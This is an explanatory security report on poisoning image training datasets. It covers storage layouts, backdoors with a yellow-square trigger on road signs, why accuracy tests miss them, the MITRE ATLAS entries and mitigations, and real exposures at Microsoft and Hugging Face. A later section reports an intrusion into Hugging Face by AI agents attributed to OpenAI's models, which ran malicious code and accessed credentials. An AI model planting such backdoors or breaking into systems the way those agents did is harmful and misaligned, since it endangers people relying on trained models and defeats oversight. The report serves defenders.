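# Tampering with image training datasets: database intrusions, published poisoned datasets and the MITRE ATLAS entries

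## How image training data is stored and what an attacker can change

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data to change how the trained model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that NIST considers the first poisoning attack to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

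To poison an image model, an attacker has to control some of the training images or their labels. One way is to break into a team's private training data. The other is to publish bad data, or take over part of a public dataset, and wait for people to train on it.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes a picture, which to a computer is a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Between the two sit the model's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Developers supply N pairs, each a picture xᵢ with its label yᵢ, and the training algorithm searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

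L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output for picture i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. The algorithm takes a small batch of pairs, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty on that batch, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. Training usually runs for many epochs, with the pairs reshuffled each time.

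No term in that formula depends on whether a label is correct. An image of a stop sign labelled "speed limit 60" enters the average with the same weight, 1/N, as a correctly labelled image.

Suppose a team trains a classifier for a car's camera on 50,000 photographs of road signs, with 2,000 in each of 25 classes. The team keeps another 5,000 photographs, 200 per class, for testing.

### The parts of a training store

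A training store consists of the files, label tables and indexes that a training job reads to get its images. The images are often kept in object storage, a service that gives each file its own address, while the labels are usually stored elsewhere. AWS's *Augmented Manifest Files for Training Jobs* describes one common layout, a text file in which each line pairs an image's storage address with its label. AWS calls this file a manifest, but it is really a label table because its example lines contain no hashes. The training job reads each line, fetches the image from the address and passes on both the image and its label.

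An index records which pictures exist and which belong to the training set. *Hiding Latencies in Network-Based Image Loading for Deep Learning* (Versaci and Busonera, 2025) describes a version built on a database. Each picture has a unique identifier, one table holds the images and another holds their metadata, and the training and test sets are lists of identifiers. Many teams instead pack thousands of pictures into large record files, which load faster but are slow and awkward to edit.

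Fetching every picture over the network in every epoch is slow, so training machines also keep copies of some of the data on their own disks. The system in *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) converts data for training and adds it to a local cache until the cache reaches its disk limit. When a machine finds the data it needs in that cache, it doesn't read from the central store.

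The table shows how one photograph of a stop sign moves through such an arrangement. The accounts and job titles are invented, but most teams will have equivalents.

| Step | What happens to the photograph | Who can write at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A survey car takes the picture and its crew uploads it | The crew, their employer, anyone holding the upload password |
| Storage | An import program saves the file at a fixed address | The import program's account, storage administrators |
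| Labelling | An annotator opens the picture and enters "stop" in the label table | Annotators, the labelling contractor, the labelling program's account |
| Indexing | A script adds the picture's identifier to the training list | Data engineers, the script's account |
| Caching | A training machine saves a resized copy on its own disk | The training job's account, administrators of the machines |
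| Training | The job reads the copy and its label | Nobody needs write access to the data here |

The labelling step depends on the storage step. A job in AWS's labelling service also finds each picture by its address. If someone swaps the file at that address before the annotator opens it, the annotator labels the swapped picture, perhaps correctly. If the swap happens afterwards, the old label stays attached to a picture the annotator never saw.

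An intruder who changes the central file after the training machines have filled their caches may have no effect on the current run. But if the machines have cached the altered file, a team that finds the damage and restores the central file can go on training on bad copies until it also clears the caches.

People outside the team can also add data to the store. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, assume a training environment that takes in data from the system's own operation as well as from its developers. If the road-sign team retrains on pictures from customers' cars, every customer has a small influence on what goes into the store.

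### Inserting, altering, relabelling and deleting

Write access is permission to add, change or delete records in a training store. It opens up four kinds of change.

An attacker can insert new examples into the training set. For instance, the attacker uploads 500 pictures of stop signs, each with a small yellow square on the sign, and adds 500 rows to the label table, labeling them "speed limit 60". The training set grows to 50,500 examples. In this store, the training job reads only what the label table and index point to, so uploading the files alone would have no effect.

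An attacker can alter existing images, for example by overwriting 500 stop-sign files with slightly different versions at the same addresses. The dataset still contains 50,000 images, and the label table is unchanged.

To relabel images, the attacker changes the label in 500 rows of the table from "stop" to "speed limit 60" without changing the images themselves. A check of only the image files will not detect this.

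Deletion differs from the other changes because the images left behind are all genuine and correctly labelled. Suppose an attacker removes 1,500 of the 2,000 stop-sign pictures, including every one taken at night. The dataset still has 48,500 images, but the model has no examples of a stop sign in the dark. NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions inserting and modifying samples but not deleting them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) includes deletion as half of a swap, in which an attacker replaces up to n training examples with arbitrary ones. Counting files would not reveal a swap of 500 road signs, because the total would still be 50,000.

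The changes an attacker can make depend on which part of the store the stolen account can write to. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models that predict quantities rather than classes, distinguishes attackers who can change only labels, only inputs, or both. The same division fits an image store. An attacker who can write only to the label table can relabel images but cannot add a yellow square to them. Write access to object storage alone lets an attacker alter the images but not the labels annotators gave them. This leads to clean-label poisoning, where every altered image still has a label that a human would call correct.

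### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. They might randomly scramble the labels of 10,000 road sign images, hoping to make the classifier useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that simple label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. Developers also tend to notice this kind of attack because it lowers the accuracy figures they already check.

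In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs. The attacker might want the classifier to read the stop sign at one junction as "speed limit 60" and to work normally everywhere else, without anyone having to alter the sign. According to NIST, this is fairly easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because they can insert several similar pictures with the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder case, in which the attacker cannot set labels.

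A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. After training on the 500 pictures with yellow squares, the classifier may label any stop sign with such a square as "speed limit 60". The attacker must also get the square in front of the camera, for instance by putting a sticker on a real sign. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

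Papers use these terms differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, treats the three aims as separate categories. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides attacks into indiscriminate and targeted, and counts backdoors as targeted. *SAGE* (2026) uses "targeted" for errors on specific test examples, and also classifies attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels. A success rate for a "targeted attack" could therefore refer to one photograph or to every photograph containing a trigger, such as a sticker.

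### Three measures, and why the accuracy test misses a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the three numbers researchers use to describe an attack's size and effect.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has inserted, altered or relabeled. If the attacker alters or relabels 500 of the 50,000 road signs, the rate is 1%. If the attacker inserts 500, it is 500 out of 50,500, or 0.99%. Abbasi and colleagues divide by the size of the original dataset, which gives 1% in both cases, but the difference hardly matters at low rates. The rate doesn't count deletions, so it is zero if the attacker only deletes 1,500 pictures.

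Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Suppose the road-sign classifier correctly classifies 4,900 of its 5,000 test images before the attack, or 98%, and 4,890 after the team retrains it on the poisoned store. Clean accuracy has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, which the team could easily attribute to the randomness of training.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. To measure it for the backdoor, a researcher takes the 4,800 test pictures that do not show a "speed limit 60" sign, adds the yellow square to each and counts how many the model labels "speed limit 60". If it labels 4,560 that way, the rate is 95%. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues uses all 5,000 test pictures, including the 200 that do show a "speed limit 60" sign, so even a model without the backdoor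 would score about 4%.

These invented figures show how a model with a serious flaw can pass an ordinary accuracy test. The test pictures contain no yellow squares, so they never trigger the behaviour that the attacker planted, and a larger test set of the same kind would not trigger it either. A targeted attack is even harder to detect this way, because one wrong answer among 5,000 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and the targeted photograph may not be in the test set.

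The problem is worse if the team draws its test pictures at random from the poisoned store, because about 1% of them, some 50 pictures, would then carry both the square and the false label. The backdoored model would classify these as "speed limit 60", matching the false label, so the backdoor would slightly raise the test score.

### Breaking in and publishing

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American and allied partners, distinguishes data that third parties collect and curate from data that an organisation fails to protect after taking it in. The first can expose an organisation to published poisoned datasets, and the second to database intrusions. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also has separate entries for poisoning training data and for publishing poisoned datasets.

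An intruder in a private store can see whatever data the stolen account can open. The intruder can then copy the look of existing pictures, pick the class with the fewest examples and make any of the four changes that the account allows. But a storage password gives no control over the model's design, the training code, the order of the batches or the date of the next run. Some research assumes a much stronger attacker, such as the one in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, who knows the model's architecture and its parameter values at every step of training. That assumption is sensible for a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't fit most intruders.

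A publisher chooses every picture and label in a dataset without having to break into anything, but cannot control what happens to the dataset after that. The road-sign team might never download it, or might filter, relabel or dilute it. If the team adds a public set of 2,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned, to its own 50,000, the poisoning rate is 0.96%. If it adds the same set to a million clean pictures, the rate is about 0.05%. The publisher also cannot delete anything from the team's private store.

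An attacker who takes over part of someone else's public dataset has even less control. *SAGE* cites earlier work in which buying expired web domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M. Those collections distribute the images' web addresses with captions, so the buyer of a domain can change the picture but not the caption.

NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires control over the training process, but also says that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of public training datasets. Both can be true because the first difficulty applies mostly to an attacker who has to break in. It is hard to tell from the poisoning literature how difficult breaking in is. Both NIST and Kiribuchi and colleagues leave conventional break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity, and a typical experiment starts with the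 attacker already able to change the data. A 95% attack success rate in such an experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to break in.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing one pixel of the stop-sign photograph and saving it produces a file with a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash as the original. A manifest lists a dataset's files and their hashes. It should include the label table and the index, because an attacker can relabel images without changing the image files.

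If a manifest is kept in the same store as the pictures, an intruder who can write to both can change a picture, calculate its new hash and update the manifest to match. A digital signature makes this tampering detectable. The maintainer signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that version. The intruder can still edit the manifest but cannot produce a valid signature for it without stealing the secret key.

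Legitimate edits change hashes too. Resizing a picture for the cache produces a new file that needs its own entry. The NSA advises that whoever revises the data should sign the revision.

Hashes and signatures can't show whether an image was tampered with before it was published. Someone who publishes a poisoned road-sign dataset can hash every file and sign the manifest, and every check will pass because the files haven't changed since publication.

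## How MITRE ATLAS classifies poisoned training data

*ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It is the equivalent of ATT&CK, MITRE's better-known catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary networks. Each method has a number and a short description, so two companies that find poisoned data in their stored training data can both report it as AML.T0020, and readers can compare the cases.

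ATLAS overlaps with ATT&CK, and many ATLAS entries give the number of a matching ATT&CK entry. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that AI needs its own catalogue because conventional security models remain essential but don't fully cover the attacks that AI makes possible. For example, if an intruder logs in with a stolen password and changes some training pictures, a conventional investigation will find unauthorised editing of files, but the more serious damage comes later, when someone trains a model on the altered pictures.

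### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

ATLAS groups attacks by the attacker's immediate aim, which MITRE calls a tactic. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. In Resource Development, the attacker prepares things for later use, such as accounts, web domains or poisoned files. In Initial Access, the attacker gets into the system. In Persistence, the attacker keeps that access even after the victim has, for instance, changed its passwords.

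A technique is a way of carrying out a tactic, and some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. For example, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has a sub-technique called Data (AML.T0010.002), which covers attackers who reach the victim through its data sources.

Mitigations are defensive measures. MITRE links each one to the techniques it works against and adds a sentence or two on how it helps. Case studies describe particular attacks step by step, with a technique and a tactic for each step. MITRE labels each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". Most exercises are carried out by researchers or by testers whom a company has asked to attack its own systems.

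A technique can serve more than one tactic, but MITRE lists Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) only under Persistence. That fits a backdoor because, if an intruder has planted one in the road-sign classifier, the model will still misread any stop sign with a yellow square after the team cancels the stolen password. Persistence fits less well when an attacker scrambles 10,000 labels to make the classifier useless, since the goal is damage, which ATLAS calls Impact. ATLAS has a separate entry under Impact for harm to a dataset's integrity (AML.T0059), so a defender who looks up only one of the two entries will miss relevant information in the other.

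### The three maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE began grading the evidence behind each technique, using three grades defined in its *Updates* (2025). A technique is Feasible if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if a red team (testers who play the attacker) or another demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it against an AI system in a real incident.

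One incident is enough for the highest grade, Realized, so an attack with that grade may still be rare. An attack that succeeds in every laboratory test is graded only Feasible until someone tries it on something more realistic, so a low grade doesn't mean that an attack works badly.

The table gives the grades in release 2026.07 for the entries that matter most here.

| Entry | Name | Tactic | Grade |
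|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0012 | Valid Accounts | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation | Realized |
| AML.T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized |
| AML.T0010.002 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access | Realized |
| AML.T0115 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Realized |
| AML.T0115.000 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
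| AML.T0115.001 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Resource Development | Realized |
| AML.T0008.002 | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains | Resource Development | Demonstrated |

ATLAS grades "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts" as Realized but gives its sub-technique for datasets a lower grade. A team that filters the catalogue for Realized techniques will therefore see the parent entry and may assume, without support from the dataset grade, that someone has attacked a real system with a published dataset.

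### The changes of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, ATLAS had an entry called Publish Poisoned Datasets, numbered AML.T0019. Release 2026.07 no longer includes that entry. Its content is now in AML.T0115.000, which MITRE created on 31 July along with sibling entries for published models and for published tools that AI agents use.

In the old version of MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* entry, the attacker poisons data and releases it publicly, either as a new dataset or as a poisoned variant of an existing open-source one. The new version keeps both possibilities and adds that the attacker may have manipulated the samples, labels, annotations or metadata, and may distribute the result through dataset repositories, code repositories, file-sharing services or "compromised data sources". The last category matters for image datasets because it includes an attacker who takes over part of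 somebody else's dataset without publishing one of their own.

On the same day, MITRE renamed AML.T0020 from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning" and rewrote its description. The old description was of a backdoor attack, in which an attacker modifies data or labels to plant a hidden weakness that a trigger activates later. It left out attackers who want to ruin the model's accuracy or make it misread one particular photograph, and it didn't mention deleting data.

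The new text covers all of these. MITRE now lists adding, removing and modifying samples and altering labels, the four changes that write access to a training store allows. The possible results include targeted errors and worse performance as well as backdoors. MITRE has also added tampering with feedback and with the way data is collected, so the entry would now cover a driver who feeds misleading pictures to the road-sign team from a customer's car. MITRE also warns that a model may keep the behaviour it learned from poisoned data after that data has been removed, so a team that restores a clean backup may still need to replace the old model.

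The rewritten entry omits two points from the old version, that poisoning may not require any change to the labels and that the weaknesses it introduces may be hard to detect. The new entry lists changes to samples and changes to labels separately, so a reader could still infer that clean-label poisoning is possible, but it no longer includes an explicit warning.

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, still listed the obsolete number AML.T0019 and the old text of AML.T0020 on 24 August 2026. It links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both touch, but it had no such objects on file for either entry, so anyone looking there for a defence against published poisoned datasets would have found none. ATLAS release 2026.07 also still uses the old name of AML.T0020 in its Data entry, which MITRE last edited in May.

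The record for AML.T0115.000 doesn't list its previous number, AML.T0019. Searching old incident reports for the new number will find nothing from before July 2026, so finding earlier cases of poisoned datasets requires searching for AML.T0019 too. Renumbering may happen more often now because, according to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Later releases may already have changed the wording or the grades again, so it is sensible to cite the release along with the entry number.

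### The cases behind the grades

A technique's record in ATLAS includes its grade but no reason for it, so the evidence has to come from the case studies. For Training Data Poisoning, the two incidents that best fit the description do not involve images.

One case study is VirusTotal Poisoning (AML.CS0002), which MITRE dates to 2020. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an odd rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to a batch of samples uploaded within a short time. The samples shared a compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar. Somebody had used a tool to make mutated versions of one original file. Some of these wouldn't run, yet they still counted as members of the same family.

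If a security company trained a detector on those files, the detector might learn to treat harmless code as ransomware. But in its summary, MITRE names no detector trained on them and reports no change in any detector's behavior. Although the case is good evidence that someone flooded a shared data source with misleading samples, the evidence that they poisoned a model is rather weak.

In the other incident, Tay Poisoning (AML.CS0009), the chatbot's behaviour did change. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, Tay began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Because nobody edited a stored dataset, the incident fits the new wording about manipulated feedback much better than the old wording about modified datasets.

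In both cases, the attackers also added their material through channels open to the public, by uploading files to a website or talking to a chatbot. They didn't break into a private store or publish a dataset for others to download. So if these incidents are the reason for the Realized grade, the road-sign team can infer very little from it about those two attacks, which may be the ones it worries about most.

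The incident closest to an intrusion into a private image store is ClearviewAI Misconfiguration (AML.CS0006). Clearview AI makes a tool that searches public photographs for matching faces. In 2020 outside researchers got into its private code repository, where they found keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE comments that someone with access to the training data could make the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose, but it doesn't report that anyone altered the videos. ATLAS counts this as an incident because the exposure was real, although researchers found it.

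For published datasets, the obvious support for the Demonstrated grade is the case study on split-view poisoning (AML.CS0025), in which a listed web address serves later downloaders something different from what the dataset's maintainer saw. The case study is an exercise, and it covers image datasets, including large collections like LAION's. The researchers showed that for ten popular datasets an attacker could buy enough expired domains to carry out a poisoning attack. This is persuasive evidence of the opportunity, but it fits the grade slightly awkwardly. Demonstrated is supposed to mean success on a realistic AI system, and in MITRE's summary the researchers establish that the domains are for sale but do not train a model on what an attacker might put there.

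Published models have the higher grade, but the case studies suggest that this is because they have been used to deliver malware, rather than because attackers have moved on from poisoned datasets to poisoned models. Malicious Models on Hugging Face (AML.CS0031) is a real incident from 2025, in which the models contained malware that gave the attacker control of any computer that loaded them. No one had trained them to misclassify anything. The example of a published model altered to give false information is PoisonGPT (AML.CS0019), a language model that researchers changed to give one false fact. MITRE classes it as an exercise.

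ATLAS also grades embedding malware in a model (AML.T0018.002) as Realized, but changing a model's behaviour by altering its weights or training it on poisoned data (AML.T0018.000) as only Demonstrated. The published-models entry covers both kinds of attack, so malware alone would be enough to justify its grade. The same caution applies to supply-chain compromise by data, because MITRE includes traditional malware there too.

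Because ATLAS has a separate entry for poisoned models, a single attack can also have two grades. If the road-sign team trains its classifier on poisoned pictures, the attack fits both AML.T0020, which is graded Realized, and AML.T0018.000, which is graded Demonstrated.

### Following an intruder through the catalogue

If an intruder steals the password of one of the road-sign team's data engineers and logs in with it, ATLAS classifies the login as Valid Accounts (AML.T0012). MITRE says in that entry that stolen credentials can give an intruder write access to AI artifacts, its term for things like datasets and models.

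The intruder next looks for the label table and the index. ATLAS classifies this search as Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007). Inserting the 500 mislabelled stop signs with yellow squares is Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). Overwriting, relabelling or deleting pictures would come under the same number, so readers can't tell which of the four the attacker did if a report cites only AML.T0020.

After the team retrains the classifier, the intruder has to get a yellow square in front of a camera, possibly months after the login. MITRE lists the preparation of such inputs as Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) and mentions printed stickers under Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003). An investigator who starts from a misread road sign has to work back through all of these steps and can use the entry numbers as a checklist.

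### Following a publisher through the catalogue

ATLAS classifies publishing the poisoned road-sign pictures online as AML.T0115.000, under Resource Development. At this stage, the road-sign team may not know that the dataset exists. The publisher might also build a reputation before slipping in a malicious update, and ATLAS lists this preparation separately as AML.T0111. An attacker who poisons a dataset through its list of web addresses starts with Domains (AML.T0008.002), where MITRE describes buying expired addresses.

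The attack becomes supply-chain compromise by data (AML.T0010.002) when the team downloads the dataset, and Training Data Poisoning when the team trains on the images. The victim carries out both steps, and the publisher does nothing after the upload. Once training begins, the publisher's attack proceeds in the same way as the intruder's.

ATLAS counts downloading a poisoned dataset as Initial Access, which can mislead people used to conventional security. A publisher whose dataset contains only poisoned pictures gets no login, can't read the team's files and may never find out who downloaded the data. Only the data enters the team's systems, so monitoring for strange logins would not detect the attack.

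The supply-chain entry also covers attacks on a private dataset while an outside labelling service is working on it, according to MITRE's *Data*, the copy of the entry in D3FEND. If someone broke into the road-sign team's labelling contractor and changed the labels, that would count as a supply-chain compromise in ATLAS, even though the pictures never became public and the attacker had to break in. AML.T0010.002 is therefore relevant to the team even if it never uses public data.

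### The mitigations

Nine mitigations have links to the four entries on these two paths. "Yes" marks a link in release 2026.07.

| Mitigation | Valid Accounts | Training Data Poisoning | Published datasets | Supply chain: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0001 Limit Model Artifact Release | | Yes | | |
| M0005 Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| M0007 Sanitize Training Data | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
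| M0008 Validate AI Model | | Yes | | |
| M0014 Verify AI Artifacts | | | | Yes |
| M0019 Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Yes | | | |
| M0023 AI Bill of Materials | | Yes | | |
| M0025 Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | | Yes | | Yes |
| M0035 Red teaming | | Yes | | Yes |

Access control matters most against the intruder. MITRE advises organisations to limit training data to approved users, and its note on stolen accounts adds that each account should have access only to what its owner has explicit permission to use. The general wording doesn't distinguish reading from writing, although many people on the road-sign team need to look at the pictures and hardly any need to overwrite them. The controls on production models (M0019) do less to protect a training store, because they apply to people who query a finished model.

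Sanitising data means finding poisoned examples and removing or repairing them. It is the only mitigation that MITRE links to the entry on published datasets, where MITRE says the hosting repository should inspect submissions and quarantine bad ones before listing them. The supply-chain entry covers what a team that downloads data should do. This includes recording each dataset's source and every change since (M0025), and feeding controlled untrusted datasets into its own process to see whether anyone catches them (M0035).

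Model validation (M0008) comes after training. MITRE recommends testing for backdoor triggers, which goes beyond an ordinary accuracy test, but the entry doesn't explain how to find a trigger the tester doesn't already know about. An AI bill of materials (M0023) is a list of everything that went into a model. When a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, the road-sign team can use the list to see which of its models it has to retrain, though the list won't stop an attack.

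The links for M0014, which recommends checking the cryptographic hash of every AI artifact, are harder to defend. MITRE links it to supply-chain compromise by data but not to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). Yet a signed manifest of hashes can reveal that an intruder has overwritten files, but not that the publisher poisoned the dataset before signing it. The supply-chain link is still right, since someone may tamper with an honest dataset on its way to the user. But a team that is concerned about a break-in and reads only the mitigations for AML.T0020 will not find hash checks, which are among the easiest defences to adopt.

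### Using ATLAS to plan a defence

A defender such as the road-sign team can use ATLAS to trace each attack path, check which mitigation it has in place at every step, and find gaps it might otherwise have missed, such as the labelling contractor. The team can also use the case studies to explain to a manager that the threat isn't purely theoretical.

ATLAS does not estimate how likely each technique is, and its maturity grades are a poor substitute. The grades depend on incidents that were noticed and made public, and some of the catalogue's contents come from outside submissions. A backdoor that accuracy tests don't detect may never be reported. Attackers may therefore have used published poisoned datasets even though ATLAS grades that technique "Demonstrated", and the "Realized" grade for Training Data Poisoning does not show that such attacks are common.

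Neither the ATLAS entry for Training Data Poisoning nor the mitigations include poisoning rates or attack success rates, so the team can't use them to judge whether 500 bad pictures among 50,000 are a serious problem or a negligible one. M0007 might remove nearly all of the poisoned pictures or hardly any, depending on the filter and the attack, but it is marked "yes" in both cases.

The catalogue is also general about the kind of data. MITRE marks techniques as relevant to predictive, generative or agentic AI, or to ordinary business systems, and Training Data Poisoning applies to the first three. These categories don't distinguish a model that reads road signs from one that filters email. Cunningham and Dotter describe much of the recent expansion as concerning language models and AI agents. Defenders have to consult the experiments for the details that determine whether an attack on images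 works, such as the size of a trigger or the number of altered pictures.

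## Intrusions that reached stores of AI data

In three incidents, outsiders gained write access, or something close to it, to stores of AI data. In 2023, security researchers found a link at Microsoft that granted too much access. That year, researchers also found more than 1,600 exposed access tokens, which work like passwords, belonging to users of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face itself. None of the published accounts reports a poisoned image, but one would have been much easier to notice in some cases than in others.

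### A Microsoft link with full control

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link in a public code repository so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link led to an account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. It included a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives anyone with the link certain rights over the stored files. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holders can do with them and when it expires.

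The security company Wiz wrote in September 2023, in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, that the token in this link gave "full control" over the entire storage account. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz told the company about it. The token would otherwise have worked until October 2051.

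The link did allow writing, at least when Wiz examined it, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone used it to change data. Microsoft (2023) says that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Those statements are about what outsiders could read or reach, and Microsoft doesn't mention checking the files for alterations. It's also unclear whether the account held any training images. Wiz's summary refers to "open-source training data", but the rest of its write-up describes finished models.

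Microsoft may have had trouble finding out what people did with the link. The type of token involved is generated on the user's own computer, and Azure keeps no record of its creation, so an administrator can't look up which tokens exist. Azure logs their use in detail only if the owner turns on logging for that storage account, which costs more the busier the account is. Wiz says that by default Azure keeps aggregated figures for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was online. Neither company says whether Microsoft had detailed logs. Microsoft's scan of public repositories had detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive.

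### Access tokens in public code

A Hugging Face access token is a password for programs. A developer's script can use it to download a private dataset or upload a new version. Developers sometimes publish a script with the token still in it.

In November 2023, Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of Hugging Face API tokens (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). He then queried Hugging Face to find out whether each token still worked, whose it was and what it permitted. He found 1,681 valid tokens, of which 655 had write permission. Of those 655, 77 could write to organisations' accounts. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* overstates the finding by describing all 655 as belonging to organisations.

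The tokens gave Lanyado write access to 14 datasets, which people were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. He doesn't name the datasets or say whether any contained images, and the organisations he highlights are best known for language models. He created a new model repository called "test" in the account of Meta's Llama project to prove the access was real. He reports no change to any dataset. Many of the owners revoked their tokens on the day he contacted them.

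In this case the attacker needs somebody else's password, as in an intrusion, but the altered dataset reaches everyone who downloads it, as a published poisoned dataset does. It also carries the real maintainer's name and reputation, whereas a newcomer uploading a poisoned dataset would have to build a reputation. MITRE's new entry on published datasets covers this case under "compromised data sources".

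Lanyado could establish what each token permitted, but not whether someone else had found it first. A change made with a maintainer's token would look like the maintainer's own work. To detect it, the maintainer would have to notice an update they didn't remember making or compare the dataset with a copy kept elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. A system of AI agents got in through a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing servers run malicious code. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. By the end of the month, Forlini (2026) had attributed the attack to OpenAI's models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

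The dataset that started this intrusion contained malicious code, which is different from data poisoning. Such code can take over a server when the server processes the dataset, even if nobody ever trains a model on it. Poisoned examples are only pictures and labels, which a computer can open and copy safely, and they do harm only once a model has learned from them. A dataset can have either problem without the other, so a security scan that finds no hidden code in a road-sign dataset can't rule out 500 stop signs with false labels.

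Hugging Face doesn't say whether the stolen credentials allowed the intruder to write to datasets. It says it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean. It confirms that the intruder accessed internal datasets, the closest thing here to a private training store, but doesn't say whether the intruder altered any.

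Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a longer technical report that Hugging Face published later. According to the report, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, which test how well AI systems can attack software. The intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The choice of files suggests that the agents were interested in the tests, and it gives no sign of attempted poisoning.

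Hugging Face had much better evidence for its conclusions than Microsoft has published. It analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, using AI to reconstruct the order of events and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. The recorded activity covered two and a half days, whereas the Microsoft link was online for almost three years. Searching such a short period can give a fairly convincing answer about tampering, provided the log is complete.

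### Would an intruder bother with poison?

There are good reasons to doubt that poisoning is the natural next step for an intruder who reaches AI data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) points out that people attack a system only when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. It also cites earlier criticism that real attacks don't currently need to be as complex as those in academic papers.

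In each store, an intruder could have done something easier than poisoning the data. The Microsoft account contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Its model files were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have overwritten them and infected the computers of people who downloaded the models. Wiz gives this as its example of how an attacker might have used the write access. Even an attacker who cares only about a model's behaviour may do better to replace the finished model, because the change takes effect without retraining. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said they take models from third parties and train them further.

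Poisoning is a poor choice for a criminal who wants money quickly, because the attacker has to wait for the team to retrain the classifier and put it in cars, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

There is also little public evidence that intruders poison image datasets. None of the three incidents, nor any in ATLAS, is a confirmed case. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier reports of poisoning "in the wild", and surveys such as *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) record whether practitioners say they have encountered particular threats. But a practitioner's recollection is weaker evidence than an incident report, which would identify the altered data and how the attacker reached it.

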